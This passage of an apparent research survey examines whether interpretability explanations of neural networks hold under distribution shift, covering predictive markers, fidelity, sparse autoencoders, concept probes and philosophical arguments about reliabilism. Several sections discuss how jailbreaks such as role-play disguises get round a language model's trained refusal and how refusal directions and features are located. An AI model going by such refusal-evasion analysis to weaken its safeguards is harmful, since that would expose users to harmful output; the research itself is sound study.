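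They then examined twenty published network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of parameters. The newer set always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, the image collection used for training. For the 14 designs where the two markers agreed, choosing by them gave the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) across nine other image collections. The paper reports 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

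In its table, the markers favoured the older parameters in 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older set would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), so most of the markers' success reflects a general weakness of the newer parameters, and the markers add only a little information about individual designs.

These experiments also measure transfer learning, because the researchers trained a new final layer on labelled examples of each new task. They also tested networks without retraining, on damaged pictures of familiar objects, which is closer to out-of-distribution generalisation as defined here. In that test, accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor, ahead of the markers.

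### When a prediction is also an explanation

A number can predict that a model will fail without explaining why. A developer who learns that one network has an effective dimension of 8.6 and another 10.5 may choose the second, but still doesn't know which pictures the first will get wrong or what it relies on. Such markers are useful, as a high cholesterol reading is to a patient who knows nothing about arteries. But if interpretability means that people understand how a model works, these markers contribute very little to it.

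Other predictions give us a better understanding of the model. Hierarchical heads point to a rule that a person can state and apply to any string, even though the heads themselves don't carry out that rule. The circuit alignment score is a single number, but the similarities used to calculate it can show, for example, that a model has begun to confuse dogs with horses. Counterfactual simulation can identify which step went wrong, such as working out the position of a name, but not why.

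Some internal measures can only diagnose a failure afterwards. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much the contributions of a network's internal channels on a test image differ from the training average for that image's class. This difference correlates strongly with the gap between training and test performance, with coefficients mostly above 0.8. But computing it requires the correct label for each test image, and anyone with those labels can measure the accuracy directly.

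Another internal measure duplicates information in the model's output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a small circuit to rank a language model's errors and reaches a median AUC-ROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a same-sized circuit taken from the model before extra training. According to the paper, the full model's margin between the possible answers would score perfectly, because that margin defines what counts as an error.

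Accuracy on a few labelled examples is often hard to beat as a predictor of performance on new data. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) used ten examples from a new dataset to predict which of two language models would do better on it. On three artificial tasks, counting correct answers identified the better model 90.9%, 94.5% and 89.9% of the time. Using explanations from LIME, which show how much each word influenced an answer, raised these figures slightly, to 92.8%, 94.9% and 93.5%, but required knowing in advance which words should matter.

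When no data from the new setting is available, the obvious alternative to internal measures is accuracy on familiar data, but it has had mixed success as a predictor. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) warns that lessons about network design drawn from accuracy on familiar data may not apply in new settings. Internal measures are most useful when there is no data from the new setting, or when labelling even ten examples is expensive.

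### What remains untested in larger models

None of these studies predicted the behaviour of a system as large as the leading commercial models of 2026. Huang and colleagues ran their full set of tests on a model with eight billion parameters. They also tried the city task on a model with 13 billion parameters, but only with familiar prompts. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 there, and the best version of confidence scored 0.649. On a model with 70 billion parameters, confidence reached 0.898, but they did not run counterfactual simulation because of the amount of computation it required. The bracket models of Li and colleagues had at most about 153,000 parameters, and their question-forming models had about 19 million.

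Model size is one of several obstacles to using these methods. Li and colleagues needed many models trained on the same task to learn which attention patterns went with which rule, but a company may train only a few versions of its largest model. They also expect individual heads to have less distinct roles in larger networks. Counterfactual simulation needs an algorithm to check, and nobody can write down a complete one for drafting a contract or repairing a large program. The internal measurements must also mean the same thing on new inputs as on familiar ones, which a test on familiar data can't guarantee.

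Huang and colleagues suggest that more structured tasks would be a practical place to start. For example, a model that writes medical records could insert references to entries in a patient's data instead of copying the values. Researchers could state in advance how the model should choose each entry, then check whether it had computed the right variables. Huang and colleagues do not test this proposal.

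## Do explanations remain true in new settings?

An explanation of a model can become false in a new setting even if the model still works there, and it can remain true even if the model fails. Some features that researchers found in a language model kept their meaning across languages and from text to images. Other explanations matched a model almost perfectly on familiar data but misdescribed it on new data. It therefore makes more sense to require that claims about a model hold in new settings than to require that the model itself work there.

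### Accurate models and true explanations

In the two-hospital example, suppose another model follows blood marker A whenever the record includes it, and otherwise follows marker C. Each marker is right for 80% of patients. The training hospital measures A for everyone, so "the model follows marker A" correctly explains every answer there. The new hospital measures only C. The model is still right for 80% of patients, but the explanation is false because the model never uses A there.

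By contrast, the rule "follow B" fails at the new hospital, but "the model follows the ward code" is still a true explanation of every answer the model gives there.

Let *f*(X) be the model's answer, Y the correct answer and *g*(X) the answer that the explanation leads a person to expect. Then

accuracy = P(*f*(X) = Y)
fidelity = P(*g*(X) = *f*(X))

The second formula does not include the correct answer, so if a shift changes only which answers are correct, accuracy can fall to zero while fidelity stays the same. If new kinds of input arrive, either can fall without the other. Fidelity is also a limited test because it compares only answers. It cannot distinguish the plain and scrambled diagnostic rules, which gave the same answers by very different steps.

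The pattern "the model follows marker A" was true of patients whose records include marker A, and it remains true of them. It was never true of every possible patient, because the full rule always included marker C. Whether an explanation transfers therefore depends on how widely people apply it, and the training data may not show them where it stops working.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for "the doctor", and the model uses the masculine *el*. If all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors, a neuron that makes the model use *el* might respond to the profession, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to the person being male, which would not. Both explanations would fit every training sentence, so only sentences about women doctors or men with other jobs could distinguish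 them.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Explanations also fail because people claim more than their experiments established. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about language models by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is a model's trained refusal of harmful requests, which prompts called jailbreaks get round.

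| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | People can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
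| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked in this case | The change would work on other prompts |

Evidence of association compares P(refusal | **h**), the probability of refusal given the activations **h**, with P(refusal). The two can differ because something in an earlier layer influences both the activations and the refusal. Evidence from intervention compares P(refusal | do(**h** = **h**′)) with P(refusal), where the researchers set the activations to **h**′ themselves, which rules out the earlier layer as an explanation of the difference. Huang and colleagues found that activations that affect the answer were usually the better predictors on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice.

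Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims the hardest to verify. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, but the result depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun answers the counterfactual question.

An intervention can also succeed without revealing the whole mechanism. Suppose a model has two circuits, and activating either one makes it refuse. An experiment that activates only the first circuit shows that it is sufficient for refusal, but doesn't reveal the second. If prompts in a new setting mostly activate the second circuit, an explanation that mentions only the first will be wrong about most refusals there.

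Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting parameters. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a model uses one particular set of concepts.

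Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They placed each experiment on the ladder, then placed the claim according to its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates". About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Those findings may still be correct, and the researchers may not have meant the stronger reading, since such verbs are partly a convention of the field.

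Joshi and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on one task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. This doesn't undermine the practical results, since a developer who needs to control a model only on prompts like those already tested doesn't need the wider conclusion.

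### When a causal finding carries over

Transportability is the theory of when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another. In simple cases, the calculation resembles the one for a hospital with a different mix of ages. If *z* is the type of prompt, then

effect in the new setting = Σ (effect on type *z*) × (share of type *z* in the new setting)

Suppose a change to a model's activations raises its refusal rate by 60 percentage points on direct harmful requests and by 10 points on requests disguised as role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 points. If only 20% of the prompts in deployment are direct, the average falls to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 points. Researchers can calculate the new average without repeating the experiment if they know the new mix of prompts and if the effect on each type stays the same.

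If a network's parameters are fixed, a given change to its activations has the same effect on the same prompt wherever someone runs it, whereas a drug may affect the same patient differently in another hospital. The uncertainty comes from prompts that researchers have not tried. If people invent a new kind of jailbreak, researchers have no measured effect to put into the formula.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that transportability could explain why edits to language models often fail. For instance, researchers may change a fact that a model has learned, but the model still gives the old answer when someone rewords the question. They propose using the theory to predict which prompts an edit will cover before making it, but they have not shown that this works.

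### Features that kept their meaning

*Scaling Monosemanticity* provides some of the best evidence that explanations can transfer. Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text, although Claude can also process images. One feature that was active for references to the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge.

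The researchers then gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. This is weaker evidence of transfer than the pictures, because the autoencoder's training text may have included those languages.

They also tested what the feature does by fixing it at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based the feature's description on texts where it was active but intervened on prompts where it was inactive, so the description predicted the feature's effect in a different situation.

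Testing a feature in new settings can correct its description. Researchers concluded that one feature in Claude represents many kinds of error in code, not just typing errors. It was active when a Python program misspelt "right" as "rihgt", and when the same mistake appeared in two other programming languages. It was inactive when the misspelling appeared in ordinary English, but active when a program divided by zero. When the researchers set the feature to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its mistake.

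These are chosen examples, and the researchers picked some of them because they were easy to interpret. To check four such features more systematically, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each matched the feature's description. Strong activations matched well and weak ones less well. The researchers found it harder to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present, which someone needs to know before relying on the feature to detect that concept in a new setting.

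### An autoencoder without a clear refusal feature

The data used to train an autoencoder can determine whether it has a useful feature at all. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) reports that an autoencoder trained on web text couldn't represent refusal well, while one trained on chats could. Lee and colleagues describe the failure in the other direction, citing the study as a case in which a refusal feature found in chat data failed to generalise to web text. The study did not test whether the chat-trained feature kept its meaning on web text.

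The researchers trained two sparse autoencoders on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and learned from 400 million tokens, one from web text and the other from conversations. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the model's activations that each autoencoder reproduced.

| Autoencoder's training data | Tested on chats | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
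| Chats | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Web text | 75.4 | 80.8 |

By this measure, the chat autoencoder lost only 7.0 points on web text, and the web-text autoencoder lost 5.4 on chat data. The researchers then tried to rebuild a "refusal direction" from a few features of each autoencoder. Earlier work had found this direction by taking the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to do better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder.

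That chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-text feature that contributed most was often active at the end of the assistant's answers and had no clear connection to refusal. This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a separate feature for them would take up some of the autoencoder's limited space while barely reducing its reconstruction error.

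The result is about one small model, with one autoencoder for each dataset, but it shows that an average score can hide a failure on the concept someone cares about. Unlike in the marker example, where the explanation became false, the features here gave people no simple way to explain refusal.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

Many explanations begin by simplifying a model. A researcher might keep only the directions in which its activations vary most, find out what they represent and treat the rest as unimportant. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified models still behave like the originals on new data.

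Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The models had to predict which type of closing bracket comes next, so they had to remember which bracket was still open. The models learned to do this perfectly on familiar patterns of nesting and almost perfectly on new patterns. On more deeply nested strings, their accuracy was about 75%.

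The researchers then simplified the part of the second layer that determines which earlier bracket the model attends to, reducing it from 32 dimensions to four. This left nearly all predictions on familiar patterns unchanged. On new patterns, where the original still worked, the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to generalise worse than it did.

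Another simplification had the opposite effect. The original model spreads its attention over several positions, and the researchers made the simplified version attend only to the highest-scoring one. The simplified version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Anyone relying on it would therefore have expected the original to generalise better than it did.

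An invented example shows how the first kind of mismatch can arise. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever 5*u* + *v* is positive. In familiar data, *u* is always 1 or −1, and *v* lies between −1 and 1. The sign then depends entirely on *u*, so a researcher can drop *v* without changing any answer. If *u* is 0 in a new setting, the answer depends only on *v*, and the simplified model can't predict it.

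Friedman and colleagues found signs of something similar in the bracket models. The simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it might not be enough, because a feature can matter for generalisation and still contribute little to the variation in a model's activations.

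They also trained larger, four-layer models to predict the next character in Java programs. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about as many on deeply nested Java as on shallow Java. The largest mismatch came from simplifying a head that helped to copy words from earlier in a program. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. These models are still tiny by current standards, and simplifying a whole circuit might have a larger effect.

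Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. Early research on the retina used simple bars and grids. Later experiments with more natural images found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which nobody could have discovered with the simple patterns.

### Finding a concept in several settings at once

Two methods from 2026 are meant to make explanations more reliable in new settings. The first, CARE, looks for directions **w** in a model's activations **h** that correspond to a concept. The score **w** · **h** measures how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activations along **w** should change the model's behaviour. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that a direction can fail in a new setting for two reasons. It may reflect something that merely accompanied the concept in training, or the model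 may represent the concept differently in the new setting.

Methods such as IRM, which look for a single pattern that works in every setting, address only the first of these. CARE learns a shared direction **w**₀ and, for each training setting *z*, an additional direction **w**_z at right angles to it:

combined score = **w**₀ · **h** + **w**_z · **h** + constant

A user who doesn't know the setting can drop the second term. Training requires examples labelled with both the concept and the setting.

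Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on three concepts: whether a subject is singular or plural, whether a prompt is harmful, and whether a statement about a group of people is toxic. For the first two, they paired the concept with an irrelevant feature in the training data. 95% of singular subjects were in simple sentences, and 95% of plural ones were in more complex sentences. Most harmless prompts were direct, and most harmful ones used tricks such as role-play. A direction that detected only the type of sentence or prompt would score 95% on similar data, 50% with the correlation removed and 5% with it reversed. The table gives accuracy in per cent for directions from the tenth layer of four models.

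| Concept and model | Correlation in the test | Ordinary probe | IRM | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | Same | 93.2 | 92.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | Reversed | 19.2 | 20.6 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Singular or plural, Ministral | Same | 92.9 | 91.4 | 99.0 | 93.3 |
| Singular or plural, Ministral | Reversed | 7.2 | 9.2 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
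| Harmful prompt, Gemma | Same | 94.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| Harmful prompt, Gemma | Reversed | 46.5 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Harmful prompt, Qwen | Same | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Harmful prompt, Qwen | Reversed | 33.6 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 42.0 |

In 28 of 30 tests, one of the two versions of CARE was significantly better than every other method. This count slightly overstates how well CARE would work in practice, because a user must choose a version in advance. The combined version did very badly on the reversed Ministral test, while the shared version did well. On Qwen, even the shared version did worse than guessing.

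The shared direction also worked in settings absent from training. For toxicity, the researchers left five groups of people out of training and tested directions from three model layers on each. The shared direction was the most accurate in 11 of the 15 cases. On WildGuard, a separate collection of harmful and harmless prompts, it reached 79.7%, compared with 66.5% for the best method other than CARE.

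The experiments also support Joshi and colleagues' distinction between controlling a model and explaining it. A simpler method uses the difference between the average activations for singular and plural subjects as a direction. On the reversed GPT-2 test, this direction identified the subject's number only 6% of the time, so it was mainly detecting the type of sentence. Yet it was the most effective direction for changing the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Testing only its effect on verbs might have led someone to wrongly conclude that it measured grammatical number.

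### Adjusting an autoencoder to new data

The second method starts with an existing sparse autoencoder and adjusts its dictionary, the set of directions with which it rebuilds a model's activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that new data often change the directions in which a model is most active. A dictionary trained on familiar data then points partly the wrong way. They measure the mismatch by

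faithfulness gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

Here Π_new projects activations onto the main directions for the new data, and Π_dictionary projects them onto the main directions of the dictionary. If all the activity lay along one line and a shift turned that line by 30 degrees, the old direction would miss a quarter (sin² 30°) of the activity's squared size. Lim and colleagues prove more generally that the avoidable part of this loss grows with the square of the gap.

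Their method, the geometry-adaptive explainer, first rotates the dictionary to match the new directions. It then adjusts each feature's direction to reconstruct the new activations better while keeping it close to the rotated version. It doesn't change which features are active on each input or how strongly. The method needs about 2,000 activation vectors from the new data but no labels, and takes under three seconds on the two smaller models they tested.

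Lim and colleagues tried it on web text from after the models were trained, financial filings, and prompts designed to induce false statements. They removed the 32 features that seemed most important and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell. A bigger fall suggests the features really were important. These are the results for GPT-2 with transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

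| Method | Later web text | Financial filings | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Retrained on the new data | 1.118 | 1.034 | 0.528 |
| SAEBoost, which adds features for the new data | 1.476 | 1.542 | 0.921 |
| Geometry-adaptive explainer | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 |

The method did better than full retraining while using a tiny fraction of the resources, but it did only slightly better than SAEBoost. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the same measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

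Rotating the dictionary alone reduced the gap on the misleading prompts from 7.63 to 0, but it also lowered the importance measure from 0.74 to 0.44. The full method left a gap of 1.59 and reached 0.96 on the importance measure. So the gap helps explain what can go wrong, but a small gap doesn't establish that an explanation is good.

People who use the adjusted dictionary also need to know whether each feature's description is still accurate. Keeping the activations fixed does not guarantee this, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, because adjusting a feature's direction can change its effect. In one example, three features together slightly suppressed nationality words before the adjustment and promoted them afterwards. This was an improvement, since the right answer was "American", but a description of their earlier effect would no longer have been accurate.

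### Grading the methods that produce explanations

Researchers usually don't know the correct explanation of a large model, so they need other ways to decide which explanations to trust. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two tests of consistency. The first is that a single method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. The second is that different methods with the same purpose should agree.

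Popular methods often fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which many saliency maps looked much the same for a trained network as for one with random parameters. In another study, adding a constant to the inputs changed the maps even though the network's predictions stayed the same. Schuster and Boge regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trust, since several methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

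Treating consistency as even a necessary condition needs care, because similar cases can have different correct explanations. Two patients might have nearly identical records and the same diagnosis, but only one has a result for marker A. The model that switches to marker C when marker A is missing reaches the two diagnoses in different ways. A method that gave both cases the same explanation would be consistent but wrong about one of them.

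Sanchez and Yu propose grading interpretation methods on five tiers, each requiring stronger evidence.

1. The model predicts well, and the explanation describes it accurately and is useful for the task.
2. Independent experts can check the explanations, ideally without knowing which are real and which are decoys.
3. The explanations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone who uses them.
4. The method works beyond its original dataset and context.
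5. The explanations lead to new predictions that later experiments confirm.

The fourth tier responds to a lack of testing. Researchers have often tested prediction models on dozens or hundreds of datasets, but many interpretation methods on only a few examples. Sanchez and Yu ask for broader testing and a clear account of where a method applies. They say that no method will work everywhere, so a failure can be useful if it helps show where the method stops working.

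They graded four methods, all of which Yu helped develop, and gave each only a "partial" on the fourth tier. The strongest overall was iterative random forests, which looks for combinations of features that repeatedly appear together in decision trees. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations it suggested. But its fourth-tier evidence came mainly from three biological studies and some simulations, which fell short of the standard.

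A method that recovers the right features on 95 of 100 test problems might still fail on the model that a hospital wants to understand. The score is a reason to expect the method's explanations to be right, but the hospital would still need to check the explanation on its own model and patients.

### Where a transfer requirement belongs

People often want explanations so they can anticipate what a model will do in cases they have not seen. An explanation that holds only for the examples used to find it doesn't help with that. This is a good reason to require explanations to transfer, but the model itself need not perform well in the new setting. For example, "the model follows the ward code" is useful at the new hospital because it remains true there even though the model fails.

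How widely an explanation must hold should depend on how it is used. A patient who asks why a model made a prediction that contradicted her blood marker needs an explanation that is true of her own case, even if it applies to no one else. A developer who wants to know whether the model will work at another hospital needs a claim that covers that hospital's patients. Requiring every explanation to hold in every setting would rule out useful answers to narrow questions.

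A claim meant for use elsewhere should therefore specify which inputs it covers, what it predicts about the model and how many exceptions are acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote ask for the same information when someone calls a model robust, though here the explanation is what must stay stable. For example, people can test the claim "Marker A determines the diagnosis in at least 95% of records that include it" at a new hospital using the hospital's records and access to the model, without knowing which patients are ill.

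Such a claim is harder to test before deployment, because the developer may have no records from the new hospital. Testing the explanation on altered inputs can help. For example, a developer could delete marker A from some of the old records and check whether the model's answers then follow marker C. This would reveal the second rule, but only if the developer thought to delete marker A.

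## Should transfer be a requirement of interpretability?

Transfer should not be a requirement of interpretability. The clearest formal definition that includes transfer measures how much someone gains from an explanation, but a person can understand an explanation perfectly and still do worse by following it. The reverse requirement has better support, since people may need to understand a model before they can claim it will work in a new setting. That argument is most convincing when nobody can test the model in that setting in advance.

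### A definition that includes performance on shifted data

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, start from the idea that things are interpretable only relative to a "target model", which can be a person or a program, such as a short decision tree. A procedure passes information to the target model, such as which features matter, and the researchers measure how much better the target model then does its task.

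Let M be the target model before it receives the information and M′ the same model afterwards. If e(M) is the expected error of M on the data of interest, the procedure is δ-interpretable when

e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

M′ must also belong to the same class of models as M. For instance, a linear model may receive new weights but may not become a neural network. The smaller δ is, the more interpretable the procedure. In one example, an engineer at a semiconductor plant read a list of at most four rules that a program had learned from production data. The engineer then traced a fault to the gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so failures fell from 20% to 19%, giving δ = 0.95.

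A second condition covers robustness. Let ê(M; S) be the measured error of M on a sample S. S_T is a sample of the data of interest and S_R comes from another distribution:

ê(M′; S_R) − ê(M′; S_T) ≤ γ · (ê(M; S_R) − ê(M; S_T))

The left side is how much the informed model's error rises on the other data, and the bracket on the right is the same rise for the uninformed model. In the 2017 paper, the other data come from an adversary. A longer version, *TIP* (2018), also allows data from the setting where people will use the model, and γ then measures transfer. Suppose a nurse misjudges 20% of cases at her own hospital and 30% at another. After a lesson, these rates fall to 10% and 14%. The lesson halved her error at her own hospital, so δ = 0.5. Her error rises by 4 percentage points at the other hospital instead of 10, so γ = 0.4.

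Dhurandhar and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that an observer who cannot question a learner can detect understanding only through a change in performance. Even people checking their own understanding have to try a relevant task. This is a good argument for testing explanations, and unfamiliar tasks are a natural addition to the tests, because pupils who can solve only the problems from the lesson have not learned much.

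### Understanding a bad lesson

The rule "follow B" from the two-hospital example shows where the definition goes wrong. Suppose the nurse starts by guessing and is wrong half the time at both hospitals. Someone then tells her to follow the ward code. Her error falls to 5% at the training hospital, which gives an excellent δ of 0.1. At the new hospital it is 90%, which is 85 points higher, whereas her error from guessing was the same at both. No value of γ satisfies the second condition, so the lesson fails the definition even though she understood it completely. Her error at the new hospital is high because she applies the lesson exactly.

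Dhurandhar and colleagues almost concede this. They compare the procedure to a teacher and note that a student may get worse after a lesson, which makes δ greater than 1. They call such a teacher "interpretable but bad", which makes sense only if being interpretable differs from being useful.

The definition can also be satisfied without anyone understanding the models involved. The 2017 paper states that the target model need not be interpretable, because it is only a benchmark. In one example, information passes from one neural network to another by training the second on the first one's output probabilities. The second network is less accurate (δ = 1.27) but slightly more robust to altered images (γ = 0.8), and nobody has learned how either network works.

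Whether an explanation transfers depends largely on which error we measure. In another example, researchers extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes, and they scored the tree by its fidelity to the forest. The extracted tree scored 94%, compared with 85% for an ordinary tree. If we score the nurse by fidelity too, the explanation "the model follows the ward code" is perfect at both hospitals. The framework can therefore test whether an explanation transfers without requiring the model to be accurate there.

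*TIP* provides little evidence about people in new settings. Seven of the 13 entries in its main table had no robustness test, including all four with a human target. The table gives γ as 0 for these seven, which a reader could mistake for perfect robustness. In the most direct test of understanding, 47 students read rules linking symptoms to a disease and then judged whether patients had it. They were right 97% of the time with one form of rules and 82% with another, but they were not tested on a shifted set of patients.

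The one test with a distribution shift used handwritten digits. A simple classifier gave each new digit the label of its nearest stored example, and the researchers compared five ways of choosing 200 examples to store. The best two cut the error from 25.9% to 14.8%, so δ = 0.57. All five had a γ between 0.96 and 0.98, hardly better than storing random examples. The shifted data were ten sets, each containing images of only one digit. Together, the sets had nearly the same mix of digits as the original data, so if the researchers averaged the ten results, the test could hardly have exposed a failure.

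### Asking for the end instead of the means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenges the importance of interpretability itself. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion.

- "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature such as sparsity captures it.
- In many cases people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination.
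- Achieving those ends need not involve anything that looks like an interpretation of the algorithm.
- Treating the lack of interpretability as the problem therefore narrows the search for solutions, because it mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

Developers who want a model that works at other hospitals can collect more varied X-rays or test the model on outside images. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, training on samples with equal disease rates almost closed the gap in performance between familiar and outside hospitals, without anyone having to understand the network's calculations. A developer who insisted on a readable model from the start might never have tried this.

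The argument also gives a reason to keep transfer out of the definition of interpretability. If a model had to transfer to count as interpretable, interpretable models would transfer by definition, whatever happened in hospitals. Developers could no longer use the word to ask whether inspecting a model is worth the effort.

*EIS II*, an essay that takes up Krishnan's argument from an engineer's perspective, warns against judging different classes of solution by different standards. The job classifier study allows two solutions to be compared by the same standard. Removing gender features by inspection and retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data. This comparison is informative because a person judged the features by their meaning, without knowing how accurate the repaired classifier would be.

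Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, similarly argues that researchers should ask what purpose an interpretation serves and whether a model of that kind can serve it at all. He points out that all supervised models, including linear ones, fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones, though people blame this failure on the opacity of neural networks. Replacing a network with a readable linear model would therefore not fix it.

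Krishnan's premises are not equally strong. The complaint that "interpretability" lacks a clear meaning applies more to loose uses of the word than to every definition, since Lipton's notion of simulatability is precise enough to test. The premise that other means can serve the same ends matters most for transfer. It holds where developers can get data from the new setting, or at least from several settings like it. Where they can't, they have no way to test the model from the outside, and inspecting it may be one of the few options left.

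Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety depends on understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece does not provide. Even if safety does require this kind of interpretation, it doesn't follow that an interpretable system must transfer. A recent definition doesn't require transfer either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for explanations that are about the model, refer to real things inside it, describe causal mechanisms and can be proved wrong, and a model that fails everywhere could have such an explanation.

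### When a good record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Reliabilists think doctors can likewise rely on opaque models. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the process.

Grote traces the medical version of this view to the philosopher Alex John London. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, so causal explanations of a model's output can easily mislead. London would therefore evaluate models by the same standards as other treatments, preferably in randomised controlled trials, and accept opaque models that pass.

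Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a broader theory called computational reliabilism. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may trust a dose if the system is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experiments
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
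- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts.

They also object to relying on explanations. If a second program draws a heat map to explain the first, a doctor has to trust that the map is right, and the second program may be just as opaque. Some saliency maps look the same for trained and random networks, which shows that this is a serious problem for post-hoc explanations. But the objection doesn't apply to "follow A", because a doctor can read it without a second program.

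Durán and Jongsma are somewhat inconsistent about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say again that nobody needs to open the algorithm, and add that the list of evidence can grow to include, for example, measures of a model's uncertainty. Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning across the sciences, in a chapter later published as *Beyond Transparency* (2026). In that chapter, an algorithm is reliable if people have specified, coded, used and maintained it using such evidence.

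A reliabilist needs evidence of transfer for each new setting, because a good record in one doesn't guarantee a good record in another. Durán and Jongsma accept that the same system can be more reliable in one institution than in another. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

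Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of this theory but think it leaves out the people who use the system. Someone who acts on a claim of reliability needs reasons available to them, and the stakes affect how good those reasons must be. Institutions usually have to divide the work of assessing reliability among specialists. Their view makes reliabilism more demanding but does not require transparency, since a doctor could rely on a well-run outside test without inspecting the model.

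### Why a drug trial is a poor comparison

Grote agrees that a model can generalise without being transparent, but doubts that its accuracy carries over to other hospitals the way a drug's effect may. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often apply its result outside the trial, although philosophers dispute how far they should. A model can fail even at another hospital in the same city. At a hospital in Thailand, a model that had outperformed eye specialists during development could not grade many eye photographs because of poor lighting, which would not change how a drug works.

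The Thai case is good evidence against the comparison with drugs, but it doesn't show that opacity caused the problem, because a fully readable model would have received the same dark photographs.

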